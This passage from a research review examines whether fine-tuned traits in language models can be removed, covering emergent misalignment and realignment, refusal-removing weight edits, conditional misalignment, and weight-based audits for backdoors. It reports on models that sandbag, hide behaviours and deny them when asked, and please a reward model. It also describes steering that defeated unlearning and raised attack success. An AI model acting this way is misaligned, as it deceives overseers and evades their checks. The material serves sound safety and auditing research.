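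A persona could also make a model safer. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains a safety-minded role into a model's weights as a defence against jailbreaks, many of which ask the model to play an unrestricted character. An operator might then want to merge the safe role with a more entertaining one, and nobody has shown which would prevail. An experiment could merge one safety adapter with a range of hero and villain adapters, then compare each merge with its two adapters used alone at the same strengths. It would have to include harmless requests, because otherwise a merged model that refused everything would count as a success.

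Adapters that are harmless alone can be unsafe together, as Ding showed in March 2026, so testing them one at a time can't establish that a merge is safe. Ten adapters can form 1,013 different combinations of two or more, even with fixed coefficients. An operator can't test them all, but can test the merge that users will receive, using the same coefficients and numerical precision.

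## Training a trait away, and what remains

If there is no separate adapter to detach, the model's owner can still train the model on examples that don't show the trait. This often changes the model's behaviour within a few dozen training steps, but it is harder to tell whether the trait is gone or has only stopped showing.

### How quickly behaviour changes

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-4o on 6,000 samples of insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned. They then trained it on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1% with secure code (a single ambiguous answer) and to 0.5% with health advice.

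Health advice has nothing to do with programming, so the repair spread about as widely as the damage had. But by the end of retraining, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the model trained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

Askin and colleagues tested realignment across topics more systematically, using LoRA adapters. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) and trained a misaligned adapter for each of the 12 combinations in each of three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They then retrained every misaligned model separately on 4,100 good examples from each combination, giving 144 pairings for each original model. In most pairings, retraining brought misalignment close to zero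 on a broad set of 240 prompts, whatever the subject and task of the original bad examples.

They also realigned models by distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next word fragment, using the original, aligned model as the teacher. On medical and financial questions, misalignment fell from 75.3% to 0.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 70.1% to 0.6% in Qwen3-14B. These questions included the kinds used to misalign the students, which makes the result stronger than a test on unrelated questions alone.

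Distillation worked even when the training text consisted of the harmful answers that had misaligned the student, leaving rates of 3.3% in Llama and 0.4% in Qwen. The text only determines where the two models are compared. The teacher gives the harmful words a low probability, and the student learns to do the same.

These results leave little doubt that light retraining can stop emergent misalignment on ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to train away. Retraining may also have pushed the rate of misaligned answers below the original model's instead of restoring it. The rate was 0.4% after retraining, while the original Llama's was 6.7% on a partly different set of questions.

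### Behaviour can return without the weights

In the realignment experiments of Askin and colleagues, the old weight change certainly remained. They merged the misaligned adapter into the base model, froze the result and trained a new adapter on top, so the final weights were θ_0 + τ_bad + τ_good. Removing the second adapter would restore the misaligned model.

Full fine-tuning could in principle undo an old change, since every weight is free to move. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether it does. They started from five chat models and removed refusal by editing the weights directly. If d is the model's refusal direction, scaled to length one, the edit to each matrix that writes to the model's main stream of activations is

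W′ = W − a·ddᵀW

With a = 1, the edited matrix can no longer write anything along d. They used a = 1 for the three Llama models. For the other two models, they chose a separate strength for each layer to disturb harmless answers less.

They then trained the edited models in two ordinary ways. One was supervised training on OpenOrca, a general collection of questions and answers. The other was reinforcement learning with a reward model that gives harmful replies low scores. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

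| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |
| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |

Supervised training brought back most of the refusals, although Glass and colleagues estimate that only about 0.1% of OpenOrca's answers are refusals. To see whether it had also reversed the edit, they measured how strongly each matrix wrote along d:

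ρ = (‖dᵀW_ft‖ − ‖dᵀW_edit‖) / (‖dᵀW_orig‖ − ‖dᵀW_edit‖)

Here ρ = 0 means that the edit is intact, and ρ = 1 means that the matrix writes along d as strongly as it originally did. The edit had hardly changed, even though the behaviour had largely returned. The average ρ was 0.4% over all 20 runs, which include a second edit that shortened the models' answers. For refusal after supervised training it was 1.0%, and no run exceeded 2%.

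Unedited models given the same supervised training are a better comparison than the original refusal rate. That training raised their refusals from 90% to 94%, so the edited models recovered about five eighths of the gap. SOLAR appears to recover fully when compared with its original 60%, but unedited SOLAR reached 79% after the same training.

Glass and colleagues conclude that training weakens an edit to the extent that the training data work against it. The average results for the edit that shortens answers support this. The edit cut mean length from 107.8 to 60.7 word fragments, and supervised training on data that did little to discourage brevity raised it only to 68.6. But SOLAR's answers rose to 128.2, slightly above their original length, and Qwen's also lost most of their brevity. These two models had also recovered the most refusal, so some models may lose edits more easily than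 others, whatever the data contain.

A low ρ also doesn't establish how the refusals came back. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so it is unlikely to restore much of a large edit, but restoring even 1% might matter. The training updates wrote 2.9 times as strongly along the refusal direction, d, as along random directions, but in response to different features of the input than before. The refusal direction may therefore be carrying the recovered refusals again, through new connections.

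Applying the edit again to the retrained model would test this. If the refusals vanished, the new connections along d would be responsible, and if they remained, the model would be refusing through a different mechanism. Glass and colleagues expect that the old direction no longer controls the behaviour, but they have not run the test.

They trained all the weights because they considered this the hardest test for an edit, and they expect the edit to survive LoRA training too. If the new adapter stays separate, the edit is guaranteed to survive because the edited weights are frozen. It is not known whether a LoRA adapter would restore as much refusal from the same data. An adapter has less capacity, but a trait often needs little more than a constant shift in the activations. Askin and colleagues also reversed severe misalignment with LoRA adapters.

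### Weights can mostly return without the behaviour

The merging methods TIES and DARE can reset 80 to 90% of a fine-tuned model's changed weights to exactly their base values. The model still performs about as well as before, although DARE has to enlarge the remaining changes. Resetting all of the changed weights always restores the base model's behaviour.

Researchers tested this on skills, but the arithmetic is the same for traits. The share of weights restored is therefore a poor measure of how much of a trait is gone. A trait can depend on a few large entries, and it can also stop showing in the model's behaviour while every entry stays the same.

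### Prompts that bring the trait back

A retrained model may behave well on ordinary prompts and badly on prompts that resemble the data that taught the trait. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then retrained it on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. They asked it eight standard questions about subjects such as making money quickly, with no system prompt and with one that told it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

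After 10,000 conversations, the model gave almost no misaligned answers without the system prompt. With it, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same system prompt.

The tenfold ratio is very uncertain. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three separately trained models, or 2,400 in all. A rate of 0.41% is therefore about ten answers, and a tenth of that rate is about one. The residue itself is probably real, since they found the same pattern when they retrained on a different harmless dataset and when they repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The bad answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. If the other six produced none, the rate on those two was about 1.6%.

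Retraining afterwards worked far better than mixing in good examples from the start. After mixed training on 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding system prompt, and raising the share of insecure code to 90% increased the rate only to 25.0%. One likely reason is that mixed training keeps rewarding the bad behaviour until the last step, and the model learns when to show that behaviour from the contrast between bad code and good conversation.

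Much more of a trait can remain when training associates it with a particular prompt. Inoculation prompting, the counterpart of inoculation adapters, adds a system prompt during training that makes the unwanted behaviour seem appropriate, then omits the prompt when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on a dataset with 90 answers based on Hitler's biography, all in a special format, hidden among 3,000 harmless examples. When a question asked for that format, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time.

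Seven of ten models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" adopted such a character in at most 1% of answers without the prompt. When Dubiński and colleagues put the prompt back, the rate was close to 100%. Some models also took on the persona when the system prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. The models seem to have responded more to the prompt's wording than to its meaning, so a developer who checked only for requests to play a villain could miss the problem.

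The effect on general misalignment was smaller. Inoculated models gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 6% of the time without a system prompt and 13% with the inoculation prompt, compared with 11% for models without inoculation. The persona can therefore return almost every time without everything associated with it returning as strongly.

Presenting bad training examples as legitimate can have a similar result. GPT-4.1 looked aligned after training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. But when Dubiński and colleagues added a note that the question was for a class, an average of 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The average for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so how much misalignment remains depends on the model as well as the data.

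### The rebound force and the driving force

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) derive a formula for how one small training step changes the share of replies that show a trait. The formula may help explain why a trait fades so quickly but still leaves something behind.

The simplest case is a model that answers with a single word. Let S be the probability that the word shows the trait. Let q⁺ be the model's distribution over words within the replies that show the trait, q⁻ its distribution within those that don't, and p the distribution of words in the training data. Standard training changes each word's score in proportion to its probability under p minus its probability under the model, so the score rises if the word is more common in the data than in the model's output and falls if it is less common.

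If a change to one word's score leaves the other scores alone, which Huang and colleagues call the identity kernel, a step with learning rate η gives

ΔS ≈ η S(1 − S) [(q⁺ − q⁻)·p − S Σ(q⁺_i)² + (1 − S) Σ(q⁻_i)²]

The term containing p is the driving force. It is positive when the training data resemble the model's replies that show the trait more than they resemble its other replies. The last two terms are the rebound force, which depends only on what the model already does. The rebound force usually pushes S down when S is high and up when S is low.

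The sums of squares measure how narrow each set of replies is. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and its other replies are spread evenly over five words. If it always refuses with the same word, Σ(q⁺_i)² = 1 and the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.88. If it spreads its refusals evenly over ten words, Σ(q⁺_i)² = 0.1 and the force is −0.09 + 0.02 = −0.07, so the narrow habit meets more than twelve times as much resistance as the broad one.

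The rebound force pushes the model away from its present output, and the data determine where it goes instead. If the data match the model's present output exactly, the force from the data cancels the rebound force and nothing changes. The base model does not appear in the formula, although the name "rebound" suggests a pull back toward it. The factor S(1 − S) shrinks as S approaches 1, so the formula doesn't imply that the most thoroughly trained models begin to lose a trait fastest.

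For real models, a matrix called the kernel replaces the identity matrix. It describes how strongly training on one piece of text changes the scores for another, and the full formula adds up its effects over every position in a reply. Huang and colleagues assume the kernel stays fairly stable during a short fine-tuning run. They can't measure the forces directly in a large model, so they test whether models behave as the formula predicts.

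Researchers trained all the weights of three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, in successive stages. In a safety experiment, the first stage taught safe answers and the second taught unsafe ones. Another experiment used misaligned answers first and benign ones second. In both, the models quickly returned to about their starting behaviour, however long the first stage had lasted.

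Some models learned to refuse from a single fixed sentence, and others from ten stock sentences, ordinary varied answers, or answers rewritten in ten styles. The narrower the data, the faster the models lost their safety in later training, even when that training contained only general instructions. This fits the theory, but another possible explanation is that models that memorised one sentence learned less about which requests are harmful. Either way, a trait will probably fade sooner under later training if its adapter was trained on repetitive examples rather than varied ones.

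### Matching behaviour, different probabilities

The formula also explains how a model can regain its old score but remain changed, since training can restore S without restoring q⁺ and q⁻. For example, a base model might refuse 20% of harmful requests and use ten opening words equally often when it does. After training and retraining, it might again refuse 20% but begin 60% of its refusals with the same word. A test that only counts refusals would not detect this change.

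Huang and colleagues looked for such differences in Gemma-2-2B. They picked the point in the second stage where the model's behaviour best matched its starting behaviour, then measured the average log-probability the model gave to the first-stage text. Values closer to zero mean the text is more probable. The table gives means over three runs.

| Text taught in the first stage | Base model | After 128 first-stage steps and reversal | After 1,024 first-stage steps and reversal |
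|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.863 |
| Negative film reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.902 |
| Safe answers | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.044 |
| Misaligned answers | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.143 |

The log-probability did not return to the base model's value in any run. For safe answers, the typical probability of a word fragment was 25% in the base model and 35% after the longest training and its reversal. Because these probabilities multiply across a reply, a particular safe answer of 50 fragments became about 20 million times as probable, although any one answer of that length is still extremely unlikely.

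Some of this difference may have nothing to do with the trait. Unlike the base model, the reversed models had also gone through the second stage. Training on negative reviews teaches a model about film reviews in general, which probably makes positive reviews more predictable too. A model that had only the second stage would be a better comparison. The rise between 128 and 1,024 steps is more convincing evidence of a trace from the first stage, but it is only about 0.02 for reviews, compared with about 0.10 for safe answers. This comparison is also imperfect, because models with a longer first stage may have needed a longer second one.

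The trace affected relearning when Huang and colleagues taught the trait again in a third stage. Models with a longer first stage relearned faster, although all the models began the third stage within half a percentage point of each other for safety and sentiment, and within three points for misalignment. This held for safe answers, misaligned answers and both kinds of review. A model with such a trace fails the fifth test of clean removal, which covers relearning.

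If the new training data in the refusing-model example always use the opening that became common, the overlap between q⁺ and p is 0.6 instead of 0.1, so the driving force from that overlap is six times as strong as it was for the base model. However, this only helps the model relearn particular wording. Under the identity kernel, refusals with a completely different opening would gain nothing. In a real model, the kernel would carry some of the advantage over to similar wording. Reteaching the trait with new examples in a different style would show how much of the faster relearning concerns the trait itself.

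A trait that has been trained away can also leave a trace in the model's activations. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, each active on only a small part of the text. One feature responded mainly to speech by morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to GPT-4o's activations caused misalignment. When they took the model trained on insecure code and retrained it on correct health advice, the feature became less active but stayed above its original level.

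This gives reason to suspect that the model is still dangerous, but does not prove it. In a separate experiment, the same feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the training data were incorrect, although the model gave no misaligned answers until the incorrect share was larger. Higher activity in this feature may therefore mean that a model is closer to misbehaving, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether their realigned model was easier to misalign again.

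### Do models spring back towards pretraining?

An earlier theory is that traits fade because models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues call this tendency elasticity. They treat training as data compression, because a model that predicts a text well can also store it compactly. The pretraining text is vastly larger than any alignment dataset, so in their account it influences the model far more.

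The theory predicts two effects, resistance and rebound. Resistance means that aligning a pretrained model is harder than reversing the alignment. Rebound means that training an aligned model in the opposite direction quickly returns it to its pretrained behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) restates the theory and adds that more deeply aligned models revert faster. It proposes that the most disruptive training examples are those with large gradients, where the target differs most from what the aligned model would predict.

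To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved several copies of a model during one pass of fine-tuning. They trained an earlier copy on data matched to a later one, and a later copy on data matched to an earlier one. Training the later copy towards the earlier one gave a lower training loss than the reverse for every model and dataset.

This result is consistent, but a pull towards pretraining is only one explanation. The later copy may have gone back more easily because it had already passed through the earlier state, whereas the earlier copy had never been in the later one. The relearning results of Huang and colleagues make this plausible, since their models also learned faster when they returned to something they had learned before.

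Elasticity, a pull back towards pretraining, also can't explain traces that depend on a model's history. Huang and colleagues consider their log-probabilities compatible with such a pull, but it would not by itself leave a larger trace after a longer first stage. It also doesn't easily explain why supervised training made edited models refuse again in the experiments of Glass and colleagues. Chat models learn to refuse mostly after pretraining, so a pull towards pretraining should have kept the edited models compliant. Reinforcement learning on other data did not restore refusal.

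Elasticity is a hopeful theory for someone who wants to remove a trait, because it suggests that the model's tendency to return to its base behaviour greatly helps to remove it. The experiments support the idea that an added trait is easy to suppress, but not that suppressing it removes it completely.

### When a small residue matters

In some of these findings, the residue is arguably too small to matter. A shift of 0.13 in the log-probability of film reviews harms nobody, and 0.41% is a low rate on questions chosen to bring out bad answers. The rate in ordinary use would presumably be lower still, because most real messages give a model less opportunity to misbehave. The residue is large enough to matter in the inoculated models, where a single system prompt brought a persona back almost every time.

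A low rate of misaligned answers matters more when the cue that raises it is built into a product. For example, a company might build a coding assistant whose system prompt always asks for answers in a code template, so every customer would use the model under the condition that brings out the remaining misalignment. In 100,000 conversations as risky as the test questions, a rate of 0.41% would produce about 410 misaligned answers, compared with about 40 at a tenth of that rate. Whether 410 is tolerable depends on how much harm each one could cause. A rude remark does little harm, but an agent that can delete files or send money may cause serious harm with a single bad decision.

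Long tasks also give a rare behaviour more chances to appear. If an agent takes 200 steps, and each has an independent 0.41% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure is 56%. No experiment has shown that the rate from the test questions applies to an agent's steps, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly small risks add up.

A low failure rate is also easy to miss. When a model fails 0.41% of the time, a tester needs about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and about 7,300 at a tenth of that rate. Testing prompts with the right cues takes much less work, but an owner who has lost the original training data may not know which cues to try.

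Quick relearning matters only if the model is trained again. It gives little extra help to someone who wants to misalign a model deliberately, since a few thousand bad examples are enough to misalign the original. The greater concern is accidental relearning from data that nobody would think to screen. Glass and colleagues found that training on a dataset with about 0.1% refusals restored most of the refusals that the edit had removed. Refusal was a desirable trait, but a harmful one might return in the same way.

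When Wang and colleagues trained the original GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Repeating the experiment with a model that had been misaligned and then realigned would show whether these thresholds fall. If misalignment appeared when only 5% of the health advice was bad, ordinary data cleaning would no longer protect the model. If the threshold stayed near 25%, faster relearning would matter little in practice.

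## What weight differences tell an auditor

An outside auditor often receives a finished model with little record of its training. The auditor may want to know whether someone has modified the base model, which trait the change added, or whether a trait the owner claims to have removed is gone. These questions need different evidence, so a method that answers one well may be nearly useless for another.

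### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs only the base weights to find out whether a model has changed. If the two files have the same checksum, nothing has changed. If the checksums differ, subtracting the base weights from the model's weights gives the weight delta of every matrix. A nonzero delta doesn't show that behaviour changed, since converting a model to another number format also alters its weights.

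When the only change is a folded LoRA adapter, subtracting the original model's weights from the modified model's weights returns the product BA, apart from rounding. It can't return the original factors B and A, because for any invertible matrix G, the factors BG and G⁻¹A also multiply to BA. Two adapter files can therefore contain completely different numbers and have the same effect. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by converting every adapter to its singular value decomposition before comparing it with others. Without this step, the method lost most of its advantage.

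Identifying the trait takes more, as the table shows. None of the methods requires the original training data, which owners seldom publish.

| Method | Weights | Text to run | Known examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular-vector monitoring | Base and changed model | Ordinary conversations | None |
| Activation differences | Base and changed model | Any unrelated text | None |
| Self-description | Changed model from a known base | A few questions | Hundreds or thousands of models with known traits |
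| Similarity to a known delta | Base and changed model | None | A reference delta for the trait |
| Adapter classifier | Adapter only | None | Labelled adapters for the same base |

To check a claimed removal, an auditor also needs prompts that are likely to bring the trait back. The check is much easier if the auditor has the original adapter or the training data.

### Singular vectors as detectors

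In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) look for the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's output. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the delta ΔW for the two matrices in each layer that write to the model's main stream of activations.
2. Decompose it as ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ and keep the 20 output directions u_i with the largest strengths σ_i. This gives 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 in a model with 32 layers.
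3. Run the model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.
4. Flag any new text that falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more text. The nth ordinary text has a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, the bound falls below 1% after about 256,000 texts.

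Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger made the models comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine setups, the monitor flagged 93 to 100% of the triggered answers and fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. In the ninth, a LoRA model, it flagged only 66.7% of the triggered answers. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the conversations they used to set the normal range. The result improved greatly when they chose other words.

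That failure suggests the monitor could miss personality traits. A backdoor stands out because its trigger is rare, but sycophancy can appear whenever a user states an opinion. The ordinary conversations would contain many such cases, so the monitor would count them as normal.

An auditor can instead read the texts at the two ends of each range. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ten highest and ten lowest for each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. They had found a stylistic habit that, as far as they know, nobody had documented. The number of emoji directions is only a rough guide to how often a model uses emoji, since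 OLMo had fewer than Llama but used emoji far more often.

The method also works on some models trained to forget a subject. It flagged 91.0% of answers about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget the books, and 95.4% of answers on harmful topics from a model trained to block them. It flagged only 36.2% for a third model, which was trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

Changing the activations along the same directions sometimes restored the lost abilities. The third model regained 76.9% of its original performance in biology and 38.6% in cybersecurity. In the model trained to block harmful content, this steering and a short addition to the prompt raised the attack success rate from 9.6% to 82.1%. Recovery was least successful in the Harry Potter model, even though the monitor had detected its forgotten subject well, so successful detection doesn't mean the ability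 will be easy to restore.

Those owners could have truthfully reported that their models failed tests of the forgotten subject, even though two of the three models could still do much of what they had supposedly lost. Zhong and Raghunathan studied knowledge and refusals, so it is uncertain whether a trait such as extraversion would return as easily.

The method normally needs the base model, but Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the changed weights without subtracting the base. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others, and an auditor without the base would have no way to tell which kind of model they had.

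### Activation differences on unrelated text

A trait adapter tends to push a model's activations in the same direction on every prompt. If so, its effect should be visible even on text that has nothing to do with the trait. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this idea to work out what someone trained a model on:

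1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of random web text.
2. At the middle layer, average the difference between their activations at each of the first five word fragments.
3. Translate each average difference into words by inserting it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and noting which words become likely.
4. Add a scaled copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and read the answers.

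The likely words included "stocks", "options" and "investments" for a model trained on risky financial advice, and "cat" and "kitty" for one trained to love cats through number sequences.

Minder and colleagues gave these activation results to GPT-5, which acted as the auditor and could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of 33 test models. Without the activation results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. It gave a detailed and mostly correct description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% without the activation results.

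The 91% mostly measures how often the auditor identified the subject, which may not reveal the disposition. For a misaligned model, naming medicine as the topic counted as a success, even if the auditor missed the bad advice. Given only the activation results, GPT-5 reliably detected misaligned data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models.

### Are the test models too easy?

Minder and colleagues suspect that these traces are unusually strong because the training data were so uniform. If every document is about baking, training can make all of them more probable by pushing the activations towards baking on every prompt. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned models' activations along the direction of the average difference with the base model's values. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three became better at predicting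 ordinary web text. Both changes would be expected if the push were a form of overfitting.

The researchers then mixed ordinary web text into the 40,000 documents that taught each model a set of false facts. Adding just 4,000 web texts clearly weakened the traces, and in Llama 3.2 1B the traces fell to the level of an untrained comparison. With 40,000 web texts, the auditor's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. The models, especially Llama, also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker traces. Broad training of the kind that produces chat models left little or no trace.

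Other work agrees that the training recipe matters but disagrees about how much mixing in unrelated data reduces the traces. *Diff Mining* (2026) also reports that the method does worse when the training includes such data. It instead compares the models' output probabilities, which can reveal small changes in the probabilities of unlikely words. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that mixing in chat data only partly removes the traces. In a model trained on false facts about baking, the chat data made the activations look even less natural. The kind of added text may explain the disagreement. Minder and colleagues measure traces on web text, so adding web text directly trains the model to leave its activations on such text unchanged, and chat data would do this less well.

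*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise concludes that how easily researchers can interpret a test model depends strongly on how they trained it. A high success rate on one set of test models is therefore weak evidence of success on a model from an unknown source.

A persona adapter is hard to assign to a group. Its training conversations may cover hundreds of subjects, as ordinary chat data does, but they all share one manner. If that manner pushes the model the same way on every input, an auditor might detect the push easily. An owner could still hide it, perhaps unintentionally, by mixing the persona data with ordinary conversations.

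*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives better evidence about false alarms. It trains a tool to split the activations of both models into shared and differing features, then checks whether changing a feature changes behaviour. The tool found features that did so in all ten narrowly trained models, while older tools found them in four to six. The paper calls this a false-positive rate of zero, but failing to find a real change would usually count as a miss, not a false positive. The more relevant test compared models with no fine-tuning difference, and the tool found nothing.

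An auditor may not always need to look inside the models. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare the outputs of two models and describe the differences. This did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders and usually found more abstract differences in behaviour. An auditor could reasonably start with this approach for a trait that shows in ordinary conversation. Internal methods are more useful when the trait appears only under conditions the auditor hasn't guessed.

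### Models that describe their own change

An auditor can also ask the changed model what is different about it. Models answer this poorly without help, so Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train an extra adapter to improve the answers. They make many fine-tuned copies of one base model, each with a known behaviour, and train a single adapter so that any copy it is attached to correctly describes its own behaviour. They then attach the adapter to a copy that was not used in training.

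The main test used 4,760 small LoRA adapters, each of which made the model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, when a prompt began with a secret code. The describing adapter was trained on 4,660 of these and tested on the other 100. With it attached, Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 out of 5 for naming its hidden topic, even though the question didn't contain the code. Without it, asking the model directly scored 1.21, and inferring the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

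The adapter trained to name topics worked almost as well with a different kind of trigger, but it failed on a different kind of hidden behaviour, knowledge of a news story, where it scored 1.25. A version trained to report the secret codes got none of 100 right. An auditor might therefore learn that a model has a hidden trait but not which prompts bring it out, which is a serious gap when a model misbehaves only on prompts that resemble its training data.

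Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, greatly widened the training. They used Llama-3.3-70B and hundreds of models with different kinds of behaviour, including harmful role-play, backdoors and harmless quirks. They then trained the adapter to prefer accurate reports over invented ones. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours, such as deference to the user, and are trained to deny them when asked.

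An automated investigator with this adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Each attempt allowed ten guesses and counted as a success if any was right. An auditor would therefore often get a list of mostly wrong suggestions.

Shenoy and colleagues report that the adapter also often describes traits a model does not have, particularly on the unmodified base model, where many of the reported behaviours came from the adapter's training set. In another test, it reported sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) in 33.0% of answers from two models that sandbagged and 15.8% of answers from models that did not. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, one such report should raise that estimate only to about 19%.

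A model with many related traits is harder still to audit. One test model had 52 habits that all served the goal of pleasing the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The adapter brought out 16 of them, up from two without it, but none of the answers mentioned the goal.

Models also have difficulty reporting traits that were already in the base model. When Shenoy and colleagues added a behaviour after training the describing adapter, the model reported it in 22 to 26% of answers. When the behaviour was in the base model throughout, the rate fell to 8 to 10%. This is still better than the zero rate without the adapter, but an auditor could easily miss these reports among the false alarms.

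These experiments mostly involve traits that researchers installed on purpose. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied side effects instead, in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 public adapters for two base models and measured how each had changed the model's responses to harmful requests. They then trained a describing adapter to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither. Their version processes the base model's output and the adapter's correction separately, so it works only while the adapter is still separate from the base model.

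The describing adapter for Qwen3-14B was right 56.3% of the time when both the adapter and the category of harm were new to it, compared with 48.4% for always giving the most common answer. For Gemma3-12B, the figures were 51.9% and 51.0%, so the describing adapter was hardly useful. Accuracy was higher on familiar categories of harm, at 72.6% for Qwen against 64.6% for the most common answer. These are the most realistic tests of self-description, and they suggest that a model's report is a reason to run a proper safety test but can't replace one.

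### Similarity to a known delta

An auditor who suspects a particular trait can compare the model's delta with one known to produce that trait. If τ is the delta under audit and w is the reference, the comparison is

cos(τ, w) = τ·w / (‖τ‖ ‖w‖)

Fierro and Roger, who proposed contrastive weight steering, tried this with a contrastive delta for an "evil" persona. They computed its similarity to the deltas of models trained on data that cause emergent misalignment and of models trained on control data. With a few exceptions, they could tell from the similarity which models had received the misaligning data, without having to find a prompt that produced a bad answer.

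A contrastive reference probably helps avoid false alarms. A plain evil delta would also contain the habit of talking like a person, so it would partly resemble the delta of a harmless personality. The contrastive delta cancels that shared habit.

The method can detect a trait only if someone has made a reference for it from the same base model. It gives a single number with no natural threshold, and Fierro and Roger doubt that this number would be enough to act on. They also expect the method to miss misalignment that comes from a model's reasoning at runtime rather than from a persona acquired in training.

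### Classifiers that read adapter weights

An auditor with many labelled adapters can train a classifier to sort new ones without running the model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) measured five properties of the delta in each of four attention matrices at one layer: its largest singular value, that value's share of the sum of all the singular values, how evenly the singular values are spread, the delta's overall size, and how many extreme entries it has. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combined these 20 numbers into a score.

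For each of three model families, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained this classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 of each. It made no mistakes, but with only 50 clean test adapters per family, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. The backdoors were also simple, such as printing "HACKED" after a rare word, which may explain why so much of their effect was concentrated in one singular direction. A sycophancy adapter has no trigger and may not show this pattern. The researchers also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector and doesn't try to spread the change out.

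Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tried to identify what an adapter's training rewarded. Paul made 38 adapters for one model with three billion weights. The healthy ones came from ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, while most of the others came from preference training that rewarded worse answers. A classifier separated healthy from harmful adapters perfectly, but it may only have recognised the training method, since the two groups differed in method as well as purpose.

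A comparison within preference training avoids this problem. The classifier also perfectly separated adapters whose training rewarded harmful answers from those whose training rewarded unhelpful ones. But the test set contained only five adapters, and within each group they differed mainly in how long they had trained, so they were probably very similar to the adapters the classifier had learned from.

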